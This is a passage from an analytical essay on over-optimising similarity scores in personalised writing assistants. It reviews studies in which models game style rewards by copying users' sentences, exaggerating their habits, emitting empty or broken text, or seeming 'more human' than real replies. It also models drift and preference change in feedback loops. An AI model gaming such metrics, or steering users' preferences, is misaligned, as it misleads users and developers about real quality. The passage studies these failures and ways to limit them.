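where *m* is the average of the past embeddings. The score is highest when *d* points in the same direction as *m*, even if none of her texts do. If the registers were closer together, with a cosine similarity of 0.6, a real note or letter would average 0.80 and the midway draft 0.89, so the blend would still win, but by less. If 80 per cent of her messages were notes and the registers were at right angles again, an ordinary note would score 0.80 and a perfectly good letter only 0.20. The best possible draft would score 0.82 and would be very close to a note, even if she was writing to a client.

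A developer could avoid blends by using similarity to the nearest past text instead of the average similarity. A good new letter then scores close to 1 because it resembles the old letters, while the midway draft still scores only 0.71. But an exact copy of an old letter scores 1, the highest possible score. If the user turned down one supplier in March and has to turn down another in December, a copy of the March e-mail would get the top score even though it has the wrong name and price.

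Attribution scores can favour text that exaggerates a user's habits. Suppose a user has five habits, such as opening with "Hiya" or ending with a question. Each habit appears, independently of the others, in 60 per cent of her messages and 20 per cent of other people's. A program estimating whether she wrote a draft starts from even odds. Each habit it finds multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each missing habit multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

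| Habits in the message | Share of her real messages | Probability that she wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% |
| 1 | 8% | 16% |
| 2 | 23% | 53% |
| 3 | 35% | 87% |
| 4 | 26% | 98% |
| 5 | 8% | 99.6% |

All five habits occur together in about 8 per cent of her real messages, but a program that maximises the probability would put all five in every message. A colleague would notice nothing odd about one of these drafts, but might think she was parodying herself after receiving ten, because she would practically never write ten of them in a row.

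*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in another task. A model wrote summaries of users from several sources of data, and its reward was the probability of the correct label given the summary. The summaries came to describe mainly the users' activities and contained little from the other sources. According to the paper, the model kept the decisive features and dropped subtler information that barely changed the probability. This is only an analogy for personalised writing, because the summaries described users rather than imitating them.

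### Copying in imitated reviews

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara found a case in which a model that copied got the best score. They asked six language models to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. For each imitation, the model read three of a person's reviews and wrote a new one about a different product category. In a simple prompt, they asked only for the same writing style, and in a more complex one they also described what style consists of and forbade copying sentences or phrases. The models wrote 2,400 reviews in all.

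The researchers measured success by distance in the LUAR embedding (1 minus the cosine similarity). On real reviews, two texts by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two texts by different people were 0.371 apart. A threshold of 0.2648 separated the two groups best, so an imitation counted as successful if its distance from the reviews it imitated was below that.

To measure how much the models had copied, they counted exact sentence matches. They also scored the similarity of pairs of sentences by dividing the number of three-word sequences the two share by the number that occur in either. The last column of the table gives the score of the most similar pair for each reviewer, averaged over reviewers. Ranges show the results for the two prompts. The first row compares three of a person's real reviews with three others by the same person.

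| Source of the text | Successful imitations | Exact sentence matches | Overlap of the closest sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewers themselves | n/a | 58 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 690–743 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11–17 | 0.23–0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 2–38 | 0.09–0.22 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34–47 | 0.28–0.29 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 2–3 | 0.15–0.16 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 1–13 | 0.10–0.29 |

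Gemini 3 Pro imitated best by a wide margin, but it also repeated the reviewers' sentences far more often than the reviewers repeated themselves. This comparison favours Gemini, because the human row covers more pairs of reviews and so had more chances for accidental repetition. The instruction not to copy made little difference, with 690 exact matches compared with 743 under the simple prompt. Sometimes Gemini changed only the part of a sentence that tied it to a product. For example, it copied one reviewer's sentence "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" but replaced "fitbit" with "the developers".

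The other five models made the opposite mistake. Their closest sentences overlapped less than the reviewers' own, which suggests that they left out stock phrases that a person would reuse. A good imitation would repeat some of the user's phrases, so a developer can't treat all repetition as cheating.

Gupta and Ishihara conclude that copying largely explains Gemini's lead. Gemini's imitations tended to be closer in LUAR distance for reviewers whose words it reused more (a correlation of −0.41 between word overlap and distance). But they don't report rescoring the reviews without the copied sentences, which would show how much of the lead came from copying. They also chose the 100 reviewers for their consistency, so the test couldn't show what happens with someone who writes in several registers.

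Nobody had trained these models on the LUAR score or used it to select their drafts, so the study shows that a copy can get the best score but doesn't show that optimising for the score leads a model to copy. Still, a developer who used this test to choose among the six models for a writing assistant would have chosen Gemini 3 Pro, and the assistant's users would have received reviews made partly of their own old sentences.

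### Training on a style score

Liu, Bahja and colleagues did train a model on similarity, in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*. They took a model with 8 billion parameters and trained a separate version for each of four novels: *Pride and Prejudice*, *Huckleberry Finn*, *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* and *A Tale of Two Cities*. For every prompt, the model wrote 16 stories of about 1,200 to 1,500 words, and each story received the reward

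0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness.

The style score came from an embedding model that the researchers had trained to recognise texts by the same author. The model compared each story with a passage from the novel. Another language model rated the content, and the completeness score depended on the story's length and whether it ended with the required line, "THE END".

The trained models' average style scores were 0.984 for Jane Austen, 0.962 for Mark Twain, 0.819 for Thomas Hardy and 0.807 for Charles Dickens. GPT-oss-120B, a much larger model without this training, scored between 0.370 and 0.663. The training raised the score by far more than chance would explain.

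The same style judge supplied the training reward and the test scores, so the model's score would have risen whether it had learned to write more like Austen or had found features that the judge overrates. The researchers kept the Austen and Hardy novels out of the judge's own training. This is a useful check that the judge works on unfamiliar books, but it doesn't show that the judge still works on stories by a model trained to raise its scores.

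The Austen imitations' scores hint that they exaggerate her style. A score of 1 corresponds to a similarity that only a quarter of real same-author pairs exceed, and anything more similar also scores 1. The imitations averaged 0.984 with little variation, so nearly all of them came close to a level that most real pairs don't reach. But the real pairs came from different books, while the model learned to match a single book. Even without any exaggeration, passages written to match one novel may resemble it more than a second novel by the same author would.

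The researchers warn that the judge's scores may still partly reflect shared words or topics, because it started as a model for matching texts by meaning. They also warn that training on only 50 plots may have encouraged the model to repeat structures that earn a high reward, such as similar openings. An average style score can't reveal this repetition, since a hundred stories with the same opening could each score well. Telling better imitation from exploitation of the judge would take a second judge built on different features, a count of repeated phrases across stories, and human readers, none of which appear in the paper's results.

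In an earlier paper, *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, Liu, Agarwal and May (2024) trained a model to rewrite one Reddit user's posts in the style of another. The reward was high if LUAR placed the new text close to the target author and far from the original one. In preliminary tests, some of the models learned to write only empty or very short texts. The reward did not measure whether the meaning was preserved, so a model lost no reward by deleting the message. The researchers fixed this problem by penalising changes in length, but a text of the right length can still say the wrong thing. They also used LUAR again to measure how well the final model changed style.

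### More like the user than the user's own text

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to write what a particular person would say next in a conversation. Developers use such simulators to test chatbots, but the training task is almost the same as for writing on someone's behalf. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of two rewards. One measured how well the content of the model's reply matched the person's real reply, which served as the held-out text. For the other, a judge model read the person's history and both replies, then rated which reply the person had written, on a scale from 1 (definitely the real reply) to 7 (definitely the model's).

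With the second reward, the researchers ran into the problem of exaggeration. In preliminary experiments, the model learned to write replies that the judge considered substantially more human than the real ones. They decided that this was undesirable and capped the reward, so that with a rating of *s* the model received

(min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6.

Ratings of 6 and 7 then earned no more than a 5. But a 4 means the judge can't tell the two replies apart, so the model could still gain a little by seeming more like the person than the person's own reply did.

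The researchers then showed people a user's history and two replies, one by the user and one by a model, and asked which the user had written. On conversations with chatbots, raters picked the reply of the model trained with the judge's ratings 57 per cent of the time, give or take 5 points. They picked the reply of the model trained on matching content 50 per cent of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent, because raters could only guess, so the extra 7 points can't come from closer imitation. The model may have used the person's habits more consistently than the person does, or the real replies may have been less typical than raters expected, since people don't always write in their usual style. On Reddit discussions, both models scored close to 50 per cent.

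These results also show that the reward affects which text wins. When another language model scored how well the replies matched the content of the real ones, the two trained models did about equally well, but raters found one of them more convincing on the chatbot conversations. GPT-5, which the researchers tested without training it, scored very well on content for Reddit. They think its long replies happened to cover more of the points in the real ones, but their length also made them easier to recognise as machine-written. A developer who used only the content score could have ended up with an assistant that writes too much.

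### What happened when researchers optimised ROUGE

Researchers working on automatic summaries met this problem years earlier. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained three versions of a model to summarise news articles. One learned to predict the words of summaries written by people, another was rewarded according to its ROUGE-L score against those summaries, and the third combined the two methods. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, without knowing where it came from. In the table, ROUGE runs from 0 to 100.

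| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human summaries | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE score and the lowest ratings from readers. Its summaries often ended in short, broken sentences. One summary of a report on a motor race contained "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and then trailed off into single words. That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the version trained only on human examples wrote a far more readable one that scored 41.58. Such fragments can raise the score because they may contain words from the human summary.

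Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always reached the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. The highest-scoring texts therefore differed even between two closely related formulas. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) later reported a similar loss of quality in its own experiment with ROUGE as a reward.

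Selection alone can also lower quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used best-of-n selection on summaries of Reddit posts, scoring the candidates either with ROUGE or with reward models trained on people's choices between summaries. As the number of candidates grew, quality as judged by people peaked earlier under ROUGE and at a substantially lower level. Summaries also became worse when the researchers trained a model too hard on one of the reward models.

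ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries got better. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from models trained without human feedback, ROUGE agreed with human raters about 57 per cent of the time. For summaries from a model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing, even though nobody had optimised those summaries for ROUGE. Perhaps the weaker models' mistakes showed up in their word choice, while the better summaries differed in ways that word overlap misses. If so, ROUGE will be least useful for current assistants' fluent drafts.

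These experiments come closer to showing harm than the style studies do, because people judged the optimised texts. But the raters were judging summaries, not imitations of their own writing. The 2017 model was also much weaker than current ones, which write complete sentences by default. A current model optimised in the same way might produce text that reads well, and a user could miss the damage more easily than a broken sentence.

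### Are models too poor at imitation for this to matter?

One objection is that assistants are nowhere near the maximum of any similarity score, so there is little reason to worry about what would happen there. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence that assistants are far from the maximum. They gave six models a summary of a text and five samples of its author's writing, and asked them to write the text in the author's style. The test covered 400 writers of e-mails, news articles, blogs and Reddit posts, and each model produced more than 40,000 texts. One of their measures was a program that decides whether two texts have the same author.

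According to this program, the models' e-mails matched the real author about 96 per cent of the time and their news articles 95 to 97 per cent. For Reddit the figure was 50 to 66 per cent, and for blogs only 17 to 21 per cent. Going from two writing samples to ten hardly helped.

The figure for e-mails overstates how well the models imitated people's style. When the researchers gave four of the models only the summary, without the writing samples, the program still matched about 85 per cent of the e-mails to the author. These models had no information about how the people wrote, so most of the apparent success must have come from something else, probably the content. A second program, which had to name the author, put the right person among its top five for 80 per cent of the real e-mails and for 56 to 62 per cent of the imitated ones for which the paper gives this figure.

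Most newer studies find that prompting produces weak imitations. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) tested four kinds of prompt, from a plain request to a role-play as an expert mimic, and the imitations still didn't get past established verification programs. Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, asked three older models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and for tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A simple program using eight features of the text reliably distinguished the imitations from the originals. In Gupta and Ishihara's tests, five of the six models passed the threshold in at most 2.5 per cent of cases.

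The objection is convincing for an assistant that only reads a few old e-mails before it drafts. If a program picks the best of a handful of such drafts, its choice will usually be another weak imitation, not a caricature. But these studies tested prompting, and optimisation can increase similarity much more. The story models trained on a style reward scored far above a larger model without that training. Gupta and Ishihara also cite work by Alperin and colleagues from 2025, in which more strategic attacks with open models fooled verification programs in up to 78 per cent of impersonation attempts.

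Weak imitation can also make copying more likely to win. If a model's own attempts all sound like a machine, a draft that lifts three sentences from an old e-mail will score higher than the rest, and a program that selects by similarity will pick it. The copied draft would have only a small advantage if the model could write a new letter that sounded exactly like the user. Gemini 3 Pro's results fit this pattern. Despite its copying, its average distance from the reviewers was 0.300, well above the 0.197 between two real reviews by one person. It still ranked first because the other models were much further away.

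Whether an imitation passes also depends on who or what judges it. The authorship programs detected most imitations, but the raters in the chatbot experiment could not tell the simulators' replies from real ones, even before reinforcement learning. Colleagues who read an e-mail in a hurry are probably more like those raters than like a verification program. A text can therefore score far below the maximum and still be taken for the user's own, in which case readers will attribute its mistakes to her.

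### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have optimised drafts more and more strongly for similarity and had the imitated users judge the results. Wang and colleagues' work on simulators comes closest, but it used outside judges, who were asked who had written a reply rather than whether the imitated person would have wanted to send it. Baumler and colleagues asked the writers themselves, but about drafts that were neither selected for similarity nor produced by a model trained for it.

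Such an experiment would be fairly simple. A model could write 64 drafts of an e-mail that a participant really needs to send, and a program could pick the highest-scoring draft among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. The participant would then say which of these she would send, without knowing how the program had chosen them. The experiment should use several scores, such as the average similarity to all her past texts, the similarity to the closest one, and the probability that an authorship model assigns to her, because they may fail at different points.

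The participants would also have to judge more than one e-mail at a time. They could recognise a blend from a single draft because its tone is wrong for the recipient, and a copied sentence because it has the wrong name in it. But a user shown one exaggerated message, with all five of her habits, might pick it as the one most like her and notice only after a week of such messages that every one begins with "Hiya".

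## What happens when machine drafts enter the user's history?

When the user lightly edits and sends an e-mail that the assistant drafted, the text joins her sent mail. The assistant may later look there for examples of how she writes, and a program scores its next draft against a history that now includes the earlier one. Suppose she has always signed off with "Best", but the assistant tends to write "Warm regards" and she rarely changes it. After a few hundred e-mails, "Warm regards" counts as one of her habits, and a draft that ends with "Best" may get a lower score.

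So far, the user's history has been a fixed standard that drafts could match too closely or in the wrong way, but when machine drafts enter the history, the standard changes too.

### A simple calculation

The following illustration uses invented numbers and reduces style to a single quantity, such as formality. Let *h* be the average formality of the user's history and *w* the formality she wants. The assistant aims for *h* but has a bias *b* towards formality, so its drafts land at *h* + *b*. The user corrects a share *e* of the gap between the draft and what she wants, and sends a text with formality

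*s* = (1 − *e*)(*h* + *b*) + *ew*.

The sent text enters the history with weight *a*, so the history changes by *a*(*s* − *h*), which equals

*a*[(1 − *e*)*b* + *e*(*w* − *h*)].

The first term in the brackets is the bias that she leaves in the text, and the second is the pull back towards what she wants. The two cancel out, and the history stops moving, when

*h* = *w* + (1 − *e*)*b*/*e*.

With *b* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.25, the history settles 0.3 above what she wants. New drafts then land 0.4 above it, and her edits bring them back to 0.3. But every draft is still 0.1 from the history, just as on the first day, so the drift doesn't change a score that compares drafts with the history.

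The weight *a* affects only the speed. The table assumes that each message has a weight of 0.01 and that the history starts out exactly as the user wants.

| Share of the gap she corrects (*e*) | Distance from what she wants after 1,000 messages | Final distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1.00 | no limit |

If *e* is 1, she rewrites every draft until it is what she wants, so the bias takes up her time but never enters the history. As *e* approaches 0, the final distance grows without limit, because her edits do almost nothing to bring the history back towards what she wants.

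Most of this error comes from the loop. If the developer had frozen the history at the start, the texts the user sent would have stayed 0.075 from what she wanted at *e* = 0.25. The loop multiplies that error by 1/*e*, which is four here.

A developer who compared each draft with the text the user then sent would see some sign of the problem, because the distance between the two grows from 0.025 to 0.1 as the user has more to correct. But this distance would understate the problem, since the sent text is itself 0.3 away from what the user wants.

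Treating the bias as constant is a simplification. It may be a pull towards the language model's usual style, which would weaken as the history approached that style. Suppose the usual style is 1 above what the user wants, and each draft lands a tenth of the way from the history towards it. With *e* at 0.25, the history settles 0.23 above what she wants, and the distance between drafts and history shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. The similarity score would improve slightly while the history moved away from what she wants.

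An assistant that imitated the history perfectly would have no bias, and the history would eventually settle at *w*. But the history would adapt slowly if she changed how she wanted to write. It would take 69 messages to close half the distance to her new style if she wrote everything herself, and 277 if she corrected only a quarter of the gap in each draft.

### Do drafts err in the same direction?

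The history drifts only if the errors tend to go the same way, since random errors would mostly cancel out in the average. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that they do. The researchers took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after feedback from an expert. They gave three language models the same first drafts and feedback.

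The language models changed the meaning more than the students did, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' small changes went in various directions. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models used 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns and 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives. These assistants weren't personalised, and one that imitates the user should have a smaller bias. But earlier studies of imitation found that current models are still far from matching most people's style, so some bias is likely to remain.

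People may also send text that they know doesn't sound like them. In another experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote alone, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the second group relied on it heavily. Compared with people who wrote alone, these heavy users were 68.9 per cent more likely to take a neutral position. They also felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as those who wrote alone.

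Because people chose how much to use the assistant, those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. Even so, the finding about satisfaction suggests that machine traces can enter the user's history not only when the writer overlooks them, but also when the writer notices them and doesn't mind enough to change them.

### How much do users correct?

No study appears to have measured *e*, but several suggest that it could be low or fall over time. In *Who Owns the Text?*, writers made fewer edits when they had suggestions than when they wrote alone. Matching the suggestions to their style did not significantly change the number of edits. Qin and colleagues found fewer edits and lighter revision when the suggestions were personalised to passages the writers had highlighted. Fewer edits don't prove that *e* is lower, because a better draft needs less correction.

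Trust may reduce *e* further. *Authorship Drift* (2026) reports that 302 people generally came to trust an assistant more during a writing session but tended to lose confidence in their own ability, and those who lost confidence were more likely to edit passively. One participant interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), a study of writing with suggestions, described reading the first few suggestions completely and then starting to accept them without reading to the end. If a user's share of corrections fell from 0.5 to 0.25 in this way, the final distance in the calculation would triple.

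### Suggestions can steer text that the user writes herself

Bhat and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a developer could protect the history by storing only the words the user typed herself. They interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece on whether social media is good for society, and showed each of them a replay of the session. While they wrote, an assistant had offered to continue the text whenever they paused for about two seconds. The researchers had set the assistant to favour or oppose social media.

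Participants described reading the suggestion and deciding whether they agreed with it, instead of finishing their own thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Suggestions could also influence people who rejected them. Two participants said that a suggestion they disagreed with made them want to argue against it, so the suggestion still determined their topic. Participants nevertheless felt in control because they could always delete or change the text.

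The researchers then analysed 1,291 sessions from a similar, earlier experiment. They sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic made the odds of that topic appearing in the essay 3.97 times as high. When they counted only words the participants had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Each further suggestion on a topic was associated with about two more words on it that participants had written themselves.

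Some of this association may exist because what people had already typed influenced the assistant's suggestions. That can't easily explain why people with the favourable assistant wrote more about staying connected, while those with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying. Bhat and colleagues say that their study is not strictly causal, and that a less opinionated assistant may have less influence. Only the interviews provide evidence that rejected suggestions matter.

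Machine drafts may influence even the sentences a user types herself. If an assistant kept suggesting apologies for late replies, she might start writing more of them, and they would enter her history even if she never accepted a suggestion.

### Has anyone observed the whole loop?

No published study appears to have followed people as a personalised writing assistant learned from texts it had helped them write, so the full loop has to be inferred from evidence about its parts. The closest long-run study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), concerns advice. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a summary of a questionnaire, and a third received no personal information. Several changes over the five days, including how close people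 felt to the chatbot, came more from repeated use than from personalisation. A study of drafts would therefore need a comparison group that used an unpersonalised assistant for just as long. It would also need to last much longer than five days, since a history of several thousand e-mails hardly changes in a week.

*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) examined language models that kept learning from text they had generated themselves. Their output became almost entirely repetitive. When a fixed copy of the model generated the training text instead, at least 98 per cent of the excess damage disappeared. Almost all the harm therefore came from feeding what the model had learned back into its next training text, rather than from training on machine text in general. This is only an analogy for personalised writing, because no person corrected the text. *Drift and selection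 in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) notes that similar loops can behave very differently when authentic data accumulates or when the process includes correction, which the user's edits supply in personalised writing.

Evidence from real users concerns whole populations. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of concepts in people's messages to chatbots after the release of new GPT versions. It interprets these drops as a sign of a feedback loop between people and models, but it measured the concepts in a population's messages, not changes in any one person's style.

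Personalisation might even protect people's individual styles. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models the loop mathematically. In each round, writers move some way towards their assistant's style, and the assistant then learns from what they write. A single shared assistant can pull all writers towards one style, whereas personalised assistants can preserve differences between them.

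A system can preserve the differences between users without giving them what they want. In the calculation above, two users who want formality levels of 0.2 and 0.6 would end up with histories at 0.5 and 0.9. The histories would still differ by 0.4, but each would be 0.3 more formal than its user wants.

In the equations of Thejaswi and colleagues, the author can also change. In a simple case, she has no fixed preference and the assistant learns only from her. In each round she moves a tenth of the way towards the assistant's style, and it then moves half of the way towards hers. They end up with exactly the same style, partly because hers has moved 18 per cent of the way towards the assistant's original style.

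### What if the user's wants change too?

The target, what the user wants, may also change along with the history. Someone who sends softened refusals for a year may come to prefer them. People's wants change for other reasons too, but here the assistant would have helped cause the change.

To include this in the calculation, suppose that each time the user sends a text, what she wants moves towards it by 0.1 per cent of the distance between them. With *a* = 0.01 and the other numbers as before, the history ends up 0.21 from what she wants at the time, instead of 0.3. But what she wants keeps moving, by about 0.23 per 1,000 messages. The assistant does better than in the original calculation if judged by her current wants, but it gets steadily worse if judged by the wants she started with.

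In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences a system should serve if it can change them. In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He objects at first, so the first exposure counts as −100, but it turns him into a believer, and every later exposure counts as +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

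Using only Bob's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If he already believes in conspiracies when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him a believer, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. A writing assistant scored against a frozen history has a similar weakness, because it keeps favouring the style the user had when the developer froze the history. Updating the history doesn't fully solve this, because it then includes both the user's new preferences and any bias the user left uncorrected.

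The user may welcome the change. Someone who writes in a second language may pick up better phrases from the drafts, and a blunt manager may be glad to have become more tactful. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence can be good, and point out that it is the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. They also observe that a different story with the same numbers as Bob's example can make the influence seem desirable. A formula based on the numbers alone therefore could not distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome influence.

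Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. One of them allows influence only if the person would be at least as well off as without the system according to every set of preferences they might come to have. The manager passes this test if he wanted to become more tactful before he began and is still glad of it afterwards. A user who drifted into a formal style without noticing fails it if she would have objected beforehand, even if she is content now. This seems a reasonable safeguard for an assistant that changes people's writing as a side effect, but it is so strict that in some cases the only option that passes is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight approaches either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

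The reply is therefore right about some users, but their satisfaction at the end of the year is weak evidence for it. The heavy users in the essay experiment were satisfied with texts that they felt were less in their own voice. It would help to know what the user wanted before she started using the assistant, and whether she noticed the change as it happened. Neither can be inferred from a similarity score, because the score can be equally high for a manager who has learned to be tactful and for a user who has stopped correcting "Warm regards".

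## Can similarity be used without being maximised?

A developer can use a similarity score without maximising it. One way is to measure how similar the user's own texts are to each other, aim for that range, and give a draft no credit for exceeding it. Two of the training experiments described earlier, one on simulated users and one on stories in the style of classic authors, capped their scores like this.

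### The range of the user's own texts

Suppose a user has sent 60 letters to clients and several hundred notes to colleagues. The developer scores each letter against the other 59, leaving out the notes, in the same way the system would score a draft. If the middle 80 per cent of these 60 scores lie between 0.62 and 0.78 (invented figures), a draft letter earns credit for similarity up to 0.78 and no extra credit above that.

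The notes need their own range, calculated only from notes. Keeping the registers apart also removes the advantage of a draft halfway between a note and a letter, because such a draft resembles neither group as closely as a real note or letter does. The method works less well for rare kinds of message. Only six of the 60 letters lie above the upper limit. With ten letters, only one would, so the limit would be little more than a guess. If the user has had an assistant for some time, the developer should calculate the range from texts she wrote before she had it.

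A cap alone doesn't stop copying. If the assistant imitates her poorly, its ordinary drafts might score 0.50 while a copy of an old letter scores 0.95. The cap reduces the copy's score to 0.78, which is still higher than the ordinary drafts' score. The developer therefore has to reject drafts above the range, or at least mark them down.

Capping the similarity score can also make drafts more uniform than the user's real messages. In the earlier example of a user with five habits, suppose a program gives full credit to any draft with at least three of them. It no longer favours the caricature with all five. But almost a third of her real messages have fewer than three, and the program would reject such drafts whenever a higher-scoring one was available. To reproduce her variety, it could pick one of her real messages at random each time and choose the draft whose score is closest to that message's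 score.

The user's own range shows where exaggeration begins, but the target may stop improving at a different point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a way to find that point, adapted from work by Moskovitz and colleagues. The researchers train a model to maximise the proxy without restraint and plot the proxy score against the score from a "gold" model that stands in for the target. They repeat this several times, record the proxy score at which the gold score peaks in each run, and choose the most cautious value. They then train the final model only until its proxy score reaches that value. For an e-mail assistant, users' judgements would have to replace the gold model, and collecting them would take much more work than calculating a range from old texts.

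Neither limit helps to choose between drafts that score within the range. A warm refusal, a curt one, and a letter with the address of an office the user has left may all score 0.70. A cap reduces the harm from exaggeration, but it doesn't help determine what the user wants to send today.

### Staying close to the original model

In training, developers usually limit optimisation with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. The training procedure then maximises

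average score − λ × KL,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model that does best by this formula writes each text *x* with a probability proportional to

*Q(x)* × e^(score/λ),

where *Q(x)* is the probability that the original model would write it.

The result depends heavily on λ. Suppose, as before, that one draft in a thousand is a copied e-mail that scores 0.95, and that all other drafts score 0.50. With λ at 0.2, the best model by this formula copies in about 0.9 per cent of cases. At 0.1 it copies in 8 per cent, and at 0.05 in 89 per cent. A developer who halves the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 to get slightly better imitation could therefore end up with an assistant that mostly repeats old e-mails.

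In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. The true reward lost to errors in the proxy depends on e^(error/λ), so it can grow exponentially as the errors get larger or the penalty gets weaker. They didn't test this part of their theory in experiments. If the score has a maximum, the growth must level off, as it does in the example once nearly every draft is a copy.

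A strong penalty holds back improvements as well as errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a language model on the scores of a single reward model. A penalty weight of 0.2 prevented over-optimisation, but the language model then gained much less true reward.

A penalty also offers little protection against scoring errors on texts the model already writes often. If half of a model's drafts are formulaic and the score overrates them, writing only formulaic drafts results in a KL divergence of just 0.69 from the original model, less than the usual formula gives for choosing the best of five drafts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) includes an example with five possible outputs, where the score overrates a worthless output that the model produces half the time. Even a method that could change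 the outputs only in a restricted way reduced their average true value from 0.31 to 0.04, while the score rose to 0.87.

Wahi also derives what a limit on KL divergence does guarantee. If the score's errors lie within a range of width *M*, a divergence of *d* can raise the average overestimate by at most *M*√(*d*/2). At *d* = 0.02, this bound is 0.1 *M*. At *d* = 1.84, the figure for the best of 16 drafts, the bound is 0.96 *M*, which is almost the full range of the errors.

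### Stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out a rule for when to stop training. They treat the proxy and the true reward as arrows with an angle θ between them, and training as a path through the possible ways of behaving. The path can follow the proxy's arrow until it reaches a limit (for example, no action can be taken more than 100% of the time). It then has to turn, and each further step gains less proxy reward for the distance covered. The rule is to stop before the path turns more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's arrow, because beyond that angle a step may reduce the true reward.

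The rule is to stop as soon as the next step's gain per unit of distance would be less than sin θ times the largest possible. For an angle of 30° the threshold is half of the maximum, and for 60° it is 87 per cent. If θ is at least as large as the real angle, the true reward can't have fallen by then. If the developer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome may be as bad as without the rule.

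Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. As optimisation increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it often stopped optimisation too soon, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall. The average loss of reward was between 10 and 44 per cent, depending on the type and size of the environment.

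With today's similarity scores, the rule would require a developer to stop very early. When one draft is chosen from a list and every draft counts equally, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between proxy and target. If the correlation of 0.244 that Baumler and colleagues found for likeness also held for the target, the angle would be 76°, and the developer would have to stop once the gain fell below 97 per cent of its maximum. To apply the rule, a developer would first need to estimate the real correlation by asking users to judge a sample of drafts.

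As Wahi points out, the true reward may already be falling by the time the similarity score stops rising, so it isn't safe to wait until then. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers HedgeTune, a method for best-of-n selection and similar techniques. HedgeTune searches for the selection strength, such as the number of drafts, that gives the highest true reward. In the paper's experiments, it did significantly better than ordinary best-of-n selection and took little extra computing. But it too needs a separate measure of the true reward.

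### Drawing at random from the better drafts

Another option is to pick at random from the high-scoring drafts instead of always taking the top one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises this idea, which its researcher Jessica Taylor calls quantilisation. The program starts from a trusted distribution, a source of actions that are rarely harmful, such as those people ordinarily take. It ranks the actions by score and draws one at random from the top share *q*, so *q* = 0.1 means the highest-scoring tenth.

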